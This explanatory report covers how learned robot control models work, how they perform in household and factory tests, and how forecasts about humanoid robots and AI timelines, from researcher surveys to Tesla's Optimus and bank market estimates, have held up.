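A wheeled robot with two arms has about 18 separate movements to control, so a chunk contains some 900 numbers. Writing them out one after another would take too long. The action expert produces them all together by a method called flow matching, which Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, set out for an earlier model. During training, the program mixes the operator's movement *a* with random noise *ω*,

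*x* = *τa* + (1 − *τ*)*ω*,

where *τ* is between 0 and 1, and the network learns to estimate the difference *ω* − *a* from the mixture. At run time it starts with pure noise and subtracts a fraction of the estimated difference at each step. Suppose that the right angle for one joint is 30 degrees and the noise happens to be 10. The difference is −20, so if the estimate is perfect, subtracting a tenth of it ten times brings the angle to 30. Black and colleagues used ten steps, and the newer model uses five. Diffusion, another common method, also turns noise into a movement step by step.

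The random start lets the network learn different ways to make a movement rather than their average. If half of the operators reached to the left of a vase and half to the right, the average movement would hit the vase. With flow matching, different starting noise can lead to a complete movement around one side or the other.

Some newer models still use tokens for everything. *PhysBrain 1.5* (2026) describes one that outputs sentences, hand movements and predictions of future scenes as tokens. The model averaged 72.5 on 28 tests, level with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading general model. Those tests measure understanding of physical scenes, so the score doesn't show how well the model would control a robot. The only evidence that it can produce movements is a set of selected examples.

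Another group of researchers wants robots to predict what a movement will do before making it. *From World Action Models to Embodied Brains* (2026) calls a network that does this a "world action model". Physical Intelligence's newer model can do something related. A separate image generator draws what the cameras should show a few seconds later, such as a gripper closed round a handle, and the model outputs movements to achieve that result.

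These models replace many of the calculations a robot traditionally needed to pick up a mug. Black and colleagues' robot had no separate software for planning a route or detecting collisions. Its builders no longer had to describe every object in the kitchen, but they also had no written rule they could inspect to see whether the arm would stop for a child.

### Homes outside the training data

Black and colleagues tested π0.5 in three real homes that were not in its training data. The robot had two arms on a wheeled base. It had to put dishes in a sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket, and many of the tasks took two to five minutes. The team ran ten trials of each task in each setting and gave partial credit, so putting half the dishes in the sink scored about 50 percent. They reported consistent success in every home. The robot could also work through a whole kitchen or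 bedroom for 10 to 15 minutes.

The training data included about 400 hours of similar robots doing chores in about 100 homes. But 97.6 percent of the examples in the first stage of training came from other sources, such as fixed arms, laboratory robots and captioned pictures from the web. When the team left out the data from other robots, the robot performed significantly worse. Leaving out the web data made little difference to how well it did the chores but made it much worse at picking out unfamiliar kinds of object on request.

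The team also trained versions on data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, using the same total amount of data for each. Performance in mock homes generally improved as the number of locations grew, and the version with 104 locations did about as well as one that had trained in the test homes. This is the best evidence so far that learning can overcome the problem of unfamiliar rooms, one of the oldest obstacles to household robots. The evidence covers a few tidying tasks, and the company that built the robot also built the mock homes and ran the tests.

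A year later, Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four unfamiliar kitchens and two unfamiliar bedrooms. In 14 scenarios, the robot had to follow three to six instructions in a row, such as moving objects or wiping up a spill. π0.7 did much better than the company's earlier models. Across all their experiments, success rates were often above 90 percent for tasks from the training data, but were between 60 and 80 percent for new tasks or familiar tasks on a different robot.

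One of those experiments compared the model with people. The team had recorded plenty of laundry folding on small, light arms but none on a pair of heavy industrial arms. The model still folded a T-shirt with the heavy arms 80 percent of the time. Ten experienced operators, who averaged 375 hours of teleoperation, succeeded 80.6 percent of the time when they first tried the task on those arms. The result shows that a skill can transfer from one robot to another, but not that the robot folds as well as a person, because the operators also had to use its clumsy grippers. Any of them could presumably have folded the shirt by hand in well under a minute.

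It is hard to know how much a "new" task differs from what is in a robot's training data. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a test in which staff told a robot to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. After a few false starts, the robot did part of the job but never finished. It did much better when somebody talked it through the steps. The team then used these coaching sessions to train the network that writes the robot's instructions, after which the robot could do the task alone about as well as with a coach. Nobody had collected demonstrations of this task, but a long search of the training data turned up two episodes in which a robot closed an air fryer, as well as some related recordings in DROID.

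None of these tests compared the robot's speed with that of a person working by hand, though speed would matter to a household. Ai and colleagues compared it with the company's earlier, specialised models, which the new one matched or beat at folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes. This is progress towards a general-purpose machine, since a single set of weights did the work of several.

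### Google's two-part system

Google DeepMind based its robot models on Gemini, its general-purpose AI model. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) reports the company's own tests of two versions. The company trained one on 2,000 to 5,000 demonstrations of each of several long, delicate tasks, such as folding an origami fox. That version succeeded 79 percent of the time on average, and it packed a lunch box, which took more than two minutes, without a failure. The company gave the other, general version no more than 100 demonstrations of each of eight shorter tasks, and it succeeded more than 70 percent of the time on seven of them.

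*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) introduces its successor, which divides the work between two models. One talks to the user, reasons about the scene and plans the steps. The other turns each step into movements and can control several kinds of robot. Shakey's software had a similar division, but the new planner learned from images and text instead of relying on hand-written facts.

Another version runs on the robot's own computer. A robot can therefore carry enough computing power to run a fairly capable model, instead of relying on remote computers as South Korea's household robots did. *Vision Language Action Models in Robotic Manipulation* (2025), a review of the field, reports that Google trained this version on demonstrations it collected with an improved ALOHA.

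### Half a million hours of human work

For the first stage of training, Generalist records people instead of teleoperating robots. It gives them inexpensive devices to wear on their hands while they work in homes, warehouses and factories. By April 2026, it had more than 500,000 hours of this data for its model GEN-1. The company then added about an hour of robot data for each new task.

The company compared three versions on three tasks, which were servicing robot vacuums, folding boxes and packing phones. Generalist gives these success rates:

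| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 (2025) | GEN-1 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing a robot vacuum | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding a box | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing a phone | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The robots also worked for long stretches without help, folding 86 T-shirts, servicing more than 200 vacuums and packing more than 1,800 blocks in a row. GEN-1 folded a box in 12.1 seconds, compared with about 34 seconds for earlier models, including Physical Intelligence's first. Since SpeedFolding, robots have become much more reliable and can do a much wider range of tasks.

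These are the company's own figures for tasks it chose, and the long runs may be the best of several. A robot that fails once in 100 attempts has a 13 percent chance of completing 200 in a row. In a factory, at 12 seconds a box, a 1 percent failure rate means one bad box about every 20 minutes. Generalist acknowledges that it has not reached a 99 percent success rate on every task it has tried, and that some uses need higher rates.

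Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, from August 2026, examines how quickly a robot can learn a new task. The company put one demonstration, lasting 3 to 12 seconds, into the model's 30-second memory without changing its weights. The robot then succeeded 59 percent of the time across ten short tasks, such as opening a zip or twisting the lid off a jar. After ten small adjustments to the weights, using five minutes of data per task, it succeeded 83 percent of the time. The demonstration could also come from a simulator, although the model had never trained on simulated data.

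For a household robot, learning from a single demonstration may matter more than a 99 percent success rate on boxes. An owner could show the robot where the cups go, whereas Unimate's owners could only teach it a fixed path. But a 59 percent success rate is much too low to trust the robot with cups, and Generalist notes that skills learned from a single demonstration break down more easily than skills trained further.

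### Whether more data reliably helps

Developers of language models found that prediction errors fall in a regular way as the amount of training data grows. This regularity, called a scaling law, often has roughly the form

error = (*c* / *D*)<sup>*α*</sup>,

where *D* is the amount of data and *c* and *α* are constants that engineers estimate from experiments. If *α* were 0.2, doubling the data would reduce the error by 13 percent, and halving the error would take 32 times as much data. For a company with 500,000 hours, that would mean 16 million. The value of 0.2 is only an illustration, but it shows that improvement can be completely predictable and still very expensive.

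Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* claims that robot models follow scaling laws. Humanoid.Guide's directory page *GEN-0* lists more than 270,000 hours of training data for that model. Generalist later trained GEN-1.5 for over eight months, and the model's error in predicting the next movement was still falling on data held back from training.

This supports the claim that prediction improves steadily with more data and computing power, but it is weaker evidence that performance on chores does too. A network can get better at predicting ordinary movements and still fail when a box flap slips. The jump from 64 to 99 percent between GEN-0 and GEN-1 doesn't isolate the effect of data, because Generalist also used more computing power and new training methods, including practice by the robots themselves. No outside group has published a formula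 that predicts a robot's success rate on a new chore from the hours of data.

Physical Intelligence's experiments suggest that the kind of data matters as much as the amount, which a forecast based only on hours of data would miss. Ai and colleagues sorted their recordings of laundry folding by quality and speed, then trained models on the best 30, 50 and 80 percent and on all of them. When the recordings had no quality labels, adding poor ones could make the robot worse. With labels, the robot kept improving as the data grew, even though the average quality fell, because the team could ask the robot for fast, high-quality work when they ran it. In another experiment, removing the most varied fifth of the data hurt performance on new tasks far more than removing a random fifth.

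### Fifty chores in a simulated house

Researchers at Stanford University organise the BEHAVIOR Challenge, the best-known independent test of household tasks. Teams submit software for a two-armed robot in a realistic simulation of a house, where it has to move between rooms, open things, cook or clean. The 2025 challenge included 50 full-length chores and 10,000 demonstrations by human operators, which totalled more than 1,200 hours, or about seven minutes each on average.

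Robot Learning Collective won the BEHAVIOR Challenge with an adaptation of the π0.5 design. On the version of the test that competitors could not see in advance, its robot finished 12.4 percent of the chores, according to the competition's *Challenge Leaderboard*. It scored 26 percent with partial credit for completed sub-goals. A team from Nvidia came second, finishing 11.4 percent of the chores, and 5 of the 18 entries finished none.

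| Test | Length of one attempt | Success | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEN-1 folding boxes, after an hour of robot data | 12 seconds | 99% | Developer |
| GEN-1.5 after one demonstration | Short, with demonstrations of 3 to 12 seconds | 59% | Developer |
| π0.7 on new tasks or robots | Up to 5 minutes | 60–80% | Developer |
| BEHAVIOR winner, 2025 | About 7 minutes for a human operator | 12.4% | Independent |

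The rows are not directly comparable, but the gap between the first and the last is large. Some of it is due to the length of the chores, and some is probably due to who chose the tasks, as it was when laboratory robots entered DARPA's contest.

The result may also understate what the best robots can do. The simulator may model contact badly, the entrants had limited time, and π0.5 was no longer its maker's best model by 2026. The simulation was easier than reality in other ways, because simulated gearboxes do not wear out. The BEHAVIOR Challenge for 2026 has 100 chores and 20,000 demonstrations, totalling 1,950 hours, and its winners are due on 4 November. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence announced a trial service that lets other groups train its latest models and run them on their own robots, which should make independent tests easier.

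### The mitten and the mess

Learning has largely overcome the poor vision that Engelberger compared to smeared glasses, but not the limited grip and touch that he compared to a mitten. Ai and colleagues' robots had grippers with two flat jaws, and their model received camera images and joint positions but no touch readings from the fingers. Such a robot can see a towel well enough to fold it, but without touch it is much harder to feel for a ring dropped behind a radiator or notice that a wet glass is starting to slip. When Black and colleagues' robot wiped up a spill, its arm sometimes hid the spill from the cameras.

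Robots also need memory for long chores. π0.5 had little, and sometimes opened and closed the same drawer several times while putting things away. *MEM* (2026) describes a Physical Intelligence system with short-term and long-term memory, and reports that it performed complex tasks lasting more than ten minutes. That would be long enough to clear a table but not to do an afternoon's housework, during which the robot would have to remember, for example, when the washing machine will finish.

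Robots have become better at correcting their mistakes. If somebody knocks a washer out of position in GEN-1's grip, the robot can put the washer down and pick it up again, or pass it to its other hand. Generalist warns that improvised behaviour nobody trained can be a liability as well as a strength, because a robot has to avoid doing harm while finishing its task.

The biggest gap in the evidence is how long these robots can keep working reliably. Generalist's published runs lasted for hours at most. In 2025 a Physical Intelligence robot made espresso for 13 hours, after it had improved through practice. A household robot would have to work for months among pets, visitors and rearranged furniture, but none of these developers has published a test of even a few weeks in an ordinary home with every failure counted. Training a better network also does not make the gears last longer, provide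 repairs at home or lower the price of the arms.

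## Forecasts made since 2016 and where they stand

In 2016, Katja Grace and her colleagues asked machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to fold laundry, build LEGO sets and run races. Some of the dates the respondents gave have passed. Since 2021, companies have also made forecasts about humanoid robots. Many of these forecasts cover a short enough period to check.

### Laundry by early 2022

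*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Each person considered a few of 32 tasks. Some gave the years by which they thought a task had a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of being feasible, and others gave the chance that it would be feasible within fixed numbers of years. The team fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and took the year when the average reached 50 percent. Between 28 and 45 people gave estimates for each task in the table.

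| Task | Even chance expected by | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-store employee | Early 2022 | Not shown |
| Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions, with non-specialised hardware | Late 2024 | Not shown |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km of city streets, on two legs | Early 2028 | Probably met in 2026 |
| Write a high-school essay that would get a high grade | Early 2026 | Met by about 2023 |
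| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | Met in about 2025 |

The laundry forecast gave too early a date. In 2022, the robot in the SpeedFolding paper took more than a minute and a half to fold each garment. Generalist and Physical Intelligence have since published folding tests, but neither timed its robot against shop staff, who also fold jeans, cardigans and dresses.

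The word "feasible" makes the exact delay uncertain. In a later round of the survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) told respondents that a task was feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. A laboratory that set out to match shop staff at folding T-shirts might now succeed. If the whole task became feasible at the end of 2026, it took 10.5 years instead of the expected 5.6, or 1.9 times as long. RAND's panel underestimated the wait for robot servants by a larger ratio.

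The running forecast may have been too cautious. In April 2026 a robot made by the Chinese phone company Honor completed a half marathon in Beijing in 50:26. At that pace it would cover 5 kilometres in about 12 minutes, compared with the men's road world record of 12:49. The robots had a separate lane, so this was not quite the race the question described, but the robot was clearly fast enough. Reinforcement learning in simulation had greatly improved robots' running, but nobody has yet made a similar advance in folding clothes.

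The researchers also got the order wrong. They expected laundry folding 28 years before top marks in the Putnam competition, one of the hardest mathematics contests for undergraduates. In late 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that a model had scored 118 out of 120 on the previous year's paper, well above the best human score. In this respect the researchers did worse than the RAND panel, which expected office work to be automated before housework. Five tasks are too few to establish a general rule, but anyone who used the 2016 survey to plan for automation would have expected it to affect shop assistants long before mathematicians.

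### How the dates moved

The team asked the laundry question again in later rounds, and *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), by Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, reports the 2019 answers. The median respondent gave a 55 percent chance that AI could fold laundry within ten years, and 92 percent within twenty. In three years, the expected date had therefore slipped by about seven years, from early 2022 to about 2028 or 2029.

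The survey's method may explain part of that shift. Only 16 people answered, and the middle half of their ten-year probabilities ran from 27 to 90 percent. They also gave probabilities for fixed years, which tends to produce later dates than asking for the year that matches a fixed probability. When Grace and colleagues asked in 2023 about machines that could do every task, the fixed-year wording gave an even chance in 34 years and the fixed-probability wording gave one in 17 years.

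The 2023 round was much bigger, with 2,778 respondents and about 250 estimates for each task. Respondents gave laundry folding at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years, or by 2033. They expected the ability to install the electrical wiring in a new house to arrive in 17 years, or by 2040. The machine would have to do this with only a one-sentence instruction and the information a human electrician would have. Among the 32 tasks also included in the 2022 survey, 21 had earlier forecasts and 11 had later ones, and the average shift was one year earlier. By then, researchers had become more optimistic about AI in general, and their first forecast date for laundry folding had already passed.

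The most recent round dates from December 2024, but its organisers did not publish it until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), respondents gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. An occupation consists of tasks, so the 56-year gap is hard to justify.

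Grace and colleagues found a similar gap in 2023 and could not explain it. They suggested, among other things, that people think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". If so, many AI researchers overlook physical work unless prompted, and the date of 2042 is really a forecast about software. Other answers in the same survey are evidence against this. When asked which occupation would be among the last that machines could take over, respondents most often named occupations in computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by science (77). Building, repair and cleaning were not among the five most common categories.

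These respondents are experts in machine learning, and few of them build robots, but that may matter less than one would expect. In 2017 Toby Walsh asked roboticists and AI experts a very similar question about human-level machines, and their median answers were 2065 and 2061 respectively, as quoted by Grace and colleagues.

### Optimus

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, announced a humanoid robot in August 2021, with a dancer in a bodysuit standing in for it on stage. The robot later became known as Optimus, and Musk hoped it would replace factory workers. He has given dates for it at least once a year since the announcement.

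| Said in | Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | A prototype | 2022 | Yes, in September 2022 |
| April 2022 | Production of the first version | 2023 | No |
| September 2022 | Customers can buy one, probably for under $20,000 | 2025 to 2027 | Not yet; no orders open in November 2026 |
| April 2024 | Useful work in Tesla's factories | End of 2024 | Trials only |
| April 2024 | Possible sales outside Tesla | End of 2025 | No |
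| June 2024 | More than 1,000 at work in Tesla | 2025 | No |
| January 2025 | Deliveries to other companies | Second half of 2026 | No, moved to late 2027 |
| March 2025 | About 5,000 built in 2025 and 50,000 in 2026 | 2025 and 2026 | No for 2025; no count for 2026 |
| October 2026 | Deliveries to other companies | Late 2027 | Not yet due |
| December 2026 | Large-scale production, and the first robots in homes | About the end of 2027 | Not yet due |

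Tesla delivered the Optimus prototype it promised but has missed nearly every target that has come due since. In January 2026, Musk told investors that Optimus was still in research and development and that Tesla's factories were not using it in any material way. Optimus had seemed more advanced at a demonstration in October 2024, where the robots poured drinks and chatted with guests. People were partly controlling them remotely, which Musk did not mention on stage.

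On 21 October 2026 Tesla announced that it had begun producing its Optimus robot in Fremont, California, where it used to build the Model S and Model X. It said these were its first production-quality humanoids. 易 (2026), in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*, an article for the Chinese business site Huxiu, points out that Tesla disclosed no output, orders or revenue for the robot and left its capacity blank in the quarterly report. The line is designed to build a million robots a year, but Musk expected to need at least another year to reach 20,000 a week, which is roughly the same rate. Tesla also plans to have the first 10,000 to 20,000 robots practice at an "Optimus Academy" to produce training data, so it could build thousands without selling any.

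Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, reports that Musk blamed the delay on the robot's hands, durability and AI. The hands need custom gears and must survive years of use. Optimus has about 10,000 parts, and the scarcest one limits how many robots Tesla can build.

One such part is the harmonic reducer, a compact gear that lets a small, fast motor turn a joint slowly and with force. 克雷西 (2026) says in *特斯拉机器人明年交付，目标年产百万台！马斯克：全球没对手* that Tesla would need 14 million of them to build a million robots, or 14 each, which is six times current world production. If Tesla bought every harmonic reducer now made, it could build about 167,000 robots a year. Musk said at the same meeting that mass production is 10 to 100 times harder than designing a prototype.

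At that meeting, on 3 December 2026, Musk gave his newest forecast, a useful Optimus at scale in about the fourth quarter of 2027, according to Modern Robotics' *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). Webtekno's *Tesla, Optimus Robotunun Seri Üretim Tarihi Belli Oldu* adds that the robot could begin to enter homes in about a year. A month before the meeting, asked on X whether consumers could order one in December, Musk answered "No." Motor1's *Tesla Could Soon Start Taking Orders For Its Humanoid Robot* notes that Tesla has never published a price, so the widely repeated figure of $20,000 is unconfirmed.

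In April 2024, Musk thought outside sales might be 20 months away. In October 2026, 30 months later, outside deliveries were still expected to be about 14 months away. The wait had shortened by only six months, and at that rate deliveries would come in 2032. This calculation is too crude to serve as a forecast, because Tesla now has a production line, which it did not have in 2024. But it does show that target dates a year or so away have been unreliable so far.

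Musk also has a large financial interest in optimism about the robot. He expects Optimus to eventually bring in about 80 percent of Tesla's revenue, and the pay award that shareholders approved in November 2025 includes a target of a million robots delivered. That target depends on deliveries, but investors who believe his predictions already value Tesla more highly.

### NEO

1X, an American company with Norwegian roots, is trying to sell to households first. In March 2025 its founder, Bernt Børnich, expected to test its NEO humanoid in a few hundred to a few thousand homes by the end of the year. The company never reported reaching that number. In October 2025 it opened orders at $20,000, or $499 a month, and promised to deliver to American customers in 2026. NEO's low weight (30 kilograms at 168 centimetres tall) and soft body make a fall or collision less dangerous.

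In a test for The Wall Street Journal around the launch, an operator in a virtual-reality headset controlled NEO's every movement. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* reports that in an early press test of this kind, the robot took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing. NEO also nearly fell over while closing the dishwasher.

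1X has said openly that human operators are part of the product. NEO is supposed to do basic chores by itself, and 1X's videos show it carrying a mug to the kitchen and watering a plant. For a job it doesn't know, the owner can book a session in "Expert Mode", in which a 1X employee in the United States steers the robot and the recording becomes training data. Coloured rings on its head show when an operator is in control. Owners can put rooms off limits, but NEO then won't enter them even on its own, so the household has to clean those rooms itself. Cooking is disabled for the first customers.

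If an operator costs 1X $20 an hour, a $499 monthly subscription would pay for about 25 hours of work, with nothing left for the robot. At two minutes a garment, the operator could fold 750 garments in that time. A person in the room would fold the same number in about three hours. 1X can therefore use Expert Mode to train the robot or handle occasional difficult jobs, but it can't afford to run the robots that way every day.

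1X opened a factory in California in April 2026 and said it would ship its NEO robot to customers that year. It is not clear whether the company has done so. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, written in the autumn, describes the deliveries as company plans, and SMARTmania's article refers to the first owners in the future tense. Neither mentions a customer who has received a NEO. Customers outside the United States will have to wait until at least 2027.

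In July 2026, Vargas described new water-resistant hands for NEO in *Home robots can already walk*. The hands use artificial tendons to move, and they can sense touch and control their force. He thought that even with a sense of touch, NEO lacked the reliable autonomy that everyday chores require.

The number of orders for NEO is a poor guide to how many people will buy one, because reserving it takes only a refundable deposit of $200, or 1 percent of the price. More than a million people reserved Tesla's Cybertruck for a refundable $100, but Tesla sold fewer than 100,000 in the first two years. According to 克雷西, Tesla now plans to phase the truck out.

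### Figure's thirty homes

The best evidence that a humanoid can do housework unaided comes from Figure, a California company. In September 2026 it tested robots in 30 homes they had never entered, without further training there. The tasks were tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, and a trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. The robots succeeded in 56 percent of trials, compared with 9 percent for an otherwise identical model that had not first learned from Figure's recordings of human behaviour.

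This test is stricter than Physical Intelligence's, which gave partial credit, and covers many more homes. But Figure chose the tasks and judged the results, and the robots had practised the same kinds of task elsewhere. If a chore takes 30 steps and any mistake spoils it, a 56 percent success rate means a mistake on about one step in 50. The robot would have to cut that rate of mistakes by a factor of nearly 60 to finish 99 percent of its chores.

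Such a robot would be almost useless to a household. If it cost $6,000 a year and tried ten short chores a day, it would save its owner only about 12 hours a year after subtracting the time spent clearing up its failures. Each hour saved would cost nearly $500. Even if the failures took no time to clear up, each hour would cost about $41, well above a cleaner's wage. Figure acknowledges that nobody has solved general humanoid robotics.

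Figure has also worked with BMW, whose South Carolina plant used the company's second model for ten months in 2025 to put sheet-metal parts in place for welding. The robot moved more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours, or one every 50 seconds, and helped to build more than 30,000 cars. This was real factory work, but each part had a known shape and destination, and BMW had to add safety barriers and improve its wireless network. The humanoid was therefore doing an industrial robot's job in a workplace prepared for it. Brett Adcock, Figure's founder, said early in 2025 that the company could ship 100,000 robots over the next four years, a forecast that comes due in 2029.

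### Who buys Chinese humanoids

Chinese companies have shipped far more humanoids than American ones. The research firm Omdia estimated that companies worldwide shipped about 13,000 in 2025, including about 5,100 from AgiBot, 4,200 from Unitree and 1,000 from UBTech. Its competitor IDC put the world total at about 18,000, and Unitree claimed to have shipped more than 5,500. Robots In Life's *Rodney Brooks Has Been Right About Humanoid Hype for 40 Years*, an unsigned blog post, gives a figure of more than 15,000. The estimates differ partly because firms disagree about whether a small robot, or one with wheels instead of legs, counts as a humanoid.

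These robots are on sale. A buyer can order and receive Unitree's G1, which starts at about $16,000, but most customers do not want it for chores. Universities and laboratories buy Unitree's robots for research, and others of its robots appear in shows, shops and exhibitions. UBTech has sold many of its robots, often with support from local governments, to data-collection centres where people steer them to record training examples. Similarly, Heathkit's HERO sold mainly to educators in the 1980s.

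Since 2020, Chinese manufacturers have shown that thousands of people and institutions will buy a humanoid robot, but not that its work is worth the price. Research demand is limited by the number of robotics laboratories, and a data-collection centre is worth its cost only if other customers eventually buy the robots it trains.

| Robots | Staged demonstration | Unaided housework | On sale | Widespread use |
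|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimus | Yes | Not shown | No | No |
| NEO | Yes | A few basic chores, by 1X's account | Orders open, deliveries unconfirmed | No |
| Figure | Yes | 56% of trials in new homes | Business pilots | No |
| Unitree, AgiBot, UBTech | Yes | Not shown | Yes, mostly for other purposes | No |

### Rodney Brooks keeps score

On 1 January 2018 Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of iRobot and Rethink Robotics, published a long list of dated predictions about cars, robots and space travel. He promised to score them every New Year's Day until 2050, when he would be 95. *Rodney Brooks Prediction Scorecard for 2023* (2023) explains his three codes: an event would happen by a certain year, no earlier than a certain year, or not in his lifetime, meaning after 2049. Several predictions concern robots that would be useful in a home.

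| Development | Date Brooks gave in 2018 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory robot that can get around almost any American home | No earlier than 2026 | Holding; no robot has shown this for stairs and heavy clutter |
| Expensive product that can do the same | No earlier than 2030 | Holding |
| Affordable product that can do the same | No earlier than 2035 | Holding |
| Robot that physically helps elderly people with several tasks | No earlier than 2028 | Holding |
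| Dexterous robot hands generally available | Between 2030 and 2040 | Not yet due |

None of these five predictions has failed, but most have had little chance to. A prediction of "no earlier than 2030" is wrong only if the event comes sooner, so a forecaster who expected nothing ever to happen would also have a perfect record so far. Musk's dates have the opposite weakness, because any delay makes them wrong. The prediction about hands is the most informative of the five because it gives both an earliest and a latest date. Tesla's continuing trouble with hands is consistent with it.

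Brooks has been too pessimistic about at least one kind of machine, the driverless taxi. In 2018 he predicted that, before 2032, no driverless taxi service in a major American city would let passengers choose any starting point and destination. Waymo opened its service to everyone in San Francisco in 2024. Its cars sometimes stop a short walk from the address, but most passengers would say that the service does what he described. Brooks does look for his own mistakes, and *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) begins with what he nearly got wrong and what surprised him.

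In mid-2026 Brooks gave up the original tables. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he explains that few dated events were left and that many technologies had developed in directions nobody expected. His yearly reviews will continue with five predictions from 2025 that run to the start of 2036. In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, he expects the dexterity of robots in real use to remain "pathetic" beside that of human hands for the whole period. He also expects walking humanoids to remain too dangerous for people to stand close to, unless engineers invent new kinds of mechanism.

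These predictions will be harder to score than the old ones. "Pathetic" has no agreed measure, so two fair judges could disagree about the same hand in 2036. The prediction about safety is clearer, because it would fail if ordinary families were living with full-size walking robots that rarely hurt anyone. NEO, which is light and soft, could be an early test if 1X delivers it in large numbers. Brooks isn't a neutral observer. His current company, Robust.AI, makes warehouse robots on wheels, and he repeats his case against humanoids on its website in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026* (Brooks, 2026).

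### Thirty-eight billion dollars or five trillion

Investment banks have made the largest forecasts. In November 2022 Goldman Sachs estimated that the market for humanoid robots might reach about $6 billion a year by 2035. Early in 2024 it raised this to $38 billion and 1.4 million robots, because AI had improved quickly and parts had become cheaper. In 2025 Morgan Stanley forecast a market of about $5 trillion a year by 2050, with a billion humanoids in use. Bank of America expected 18,000 humanoids to ship in 2025 and a million in 2030, with 3 billion in use by 2060.

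Goldman's bigger figure is the most modest of these. From about 15,000 shipments in 2025, sales would have to grow by 57 percent a year to reach 1.4 million in 2035. The number of industrial robots in the United States grew by about 35 percent a year in the 1970s, when they were already doing profitable work. Bank of America's forecast requires sales to more than double every year for five years. Its figure for 2025 was close to IDC's estimate, but the bank made that forecast during 2025, so the match is little evidence that its 2030 figure is right.

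A bank also has commercial reasons to publish such numbers. It earns fees when robot companies issue shares and commissions when clients trade them. Morgan Stanley, for instance, gave investors a list of 100 listed companies that might profit from humanoids. Its analysts may be sincere, but a bank gains little from telling clients that there is nothing to buy. No one can check the forecast for 2050 until that year, when most of the analysts who made it will have retired.

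The sixfold revision is itself a reason for caution. Goldman's analysts made it in little more than a year, during which no company sold a humanoid that did useful work in a home. They were responding to progress in AI and to prices, which matter but don't measure how often a robot finishes a chore. Even Morgan Stanley expected most of the billion robots it forecast to work in industry and commerce, with only about 80 million in homes by 2050. At the 2024 rate, households would buy 80 million domestic robots in about four years, nearly all of them floor cleaners.

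## Whether AI progress that needs physical action inherits this record

Goldman Sachs raised its humanoid forecast partly because AI had improved quickly. Many people likewise expect that if computers can prove theorems and write programs, useful robots will soon follow. Some roboticists reply that current forecasts will miss their dates for much the same reasons as the old ones did. Others think that robots that learn from data differ fundamentally from earlier ones, and that AI will also speed up robot research and production. A forecaster could also give separate dates for the software and the robots.

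### Software, laboratories and all human work

The record of robot forecasts can't apply equally to every forecast about AI, because some kinds of AI progress need much more physical action than others. Automating software research needs almost none. A system can write code, run it and study the results on existing computers, although it may need more chips and electricity as its experiments grow.

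Laboratory biology needs some physical action. A model can propose a new protein in minutes, but somebody then has to make it, add it to living cells and measure what happens. Laboratories already use robots to dispense liquids into plastic plates. The wells are always in the same positions, so the task is similar to a factory arm's. People do most of the less regular jobs, such as dissecting a mouse or noticing that a culture looks wrong. Some delays would remain even if robots did all of this work, because cells take days to grow and some drug trials are designed to run for two years.

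Work in nearly every field, from nursing to roofing, involves physical action. A forecast that all human work will be automated therefore includes a forecast about robots, even if the forecaster was thinking mainly about software.

### Model cars and office jobs

Many published forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has no agreed definition. Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from volunteers, has separate questions about a "weakly general" system and the "first general AI system". The weakly general system must pass tests a computer can take, including a conversation, a school mathematics exam and an old video game. The general system must pass harder tests of conversation, knowledge and programming, and also control a robot well enough to assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari racing car from instructions.

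The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) uses a definition that does not require robots. A system on sale must outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks. It must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

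| Question | Physical test | Median date | Quartiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | None | September 2027 | September 2026 and November 2029 |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | Assemble a model car | November 2030 | March 2028 and October 2036 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, AGI | None | 2050 | 2039 and 2065 |

The Metaculus dates are from late October 2026. The institute's dates come from its expert panel and assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80 percent chance.

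The two Metaculus medians are a little over three years apart, which is a rough upper limit on the extra time these forecasters allow for the model car, since the stronger question is also harder in other ways. The institute's experts, who didn't have to consider robots, gave a date almost twenty years later than the median for the Metaculus question that includes a robot. The strictness of the definition and the choice of forecasters therefore affect these dates far more than the physical test does.

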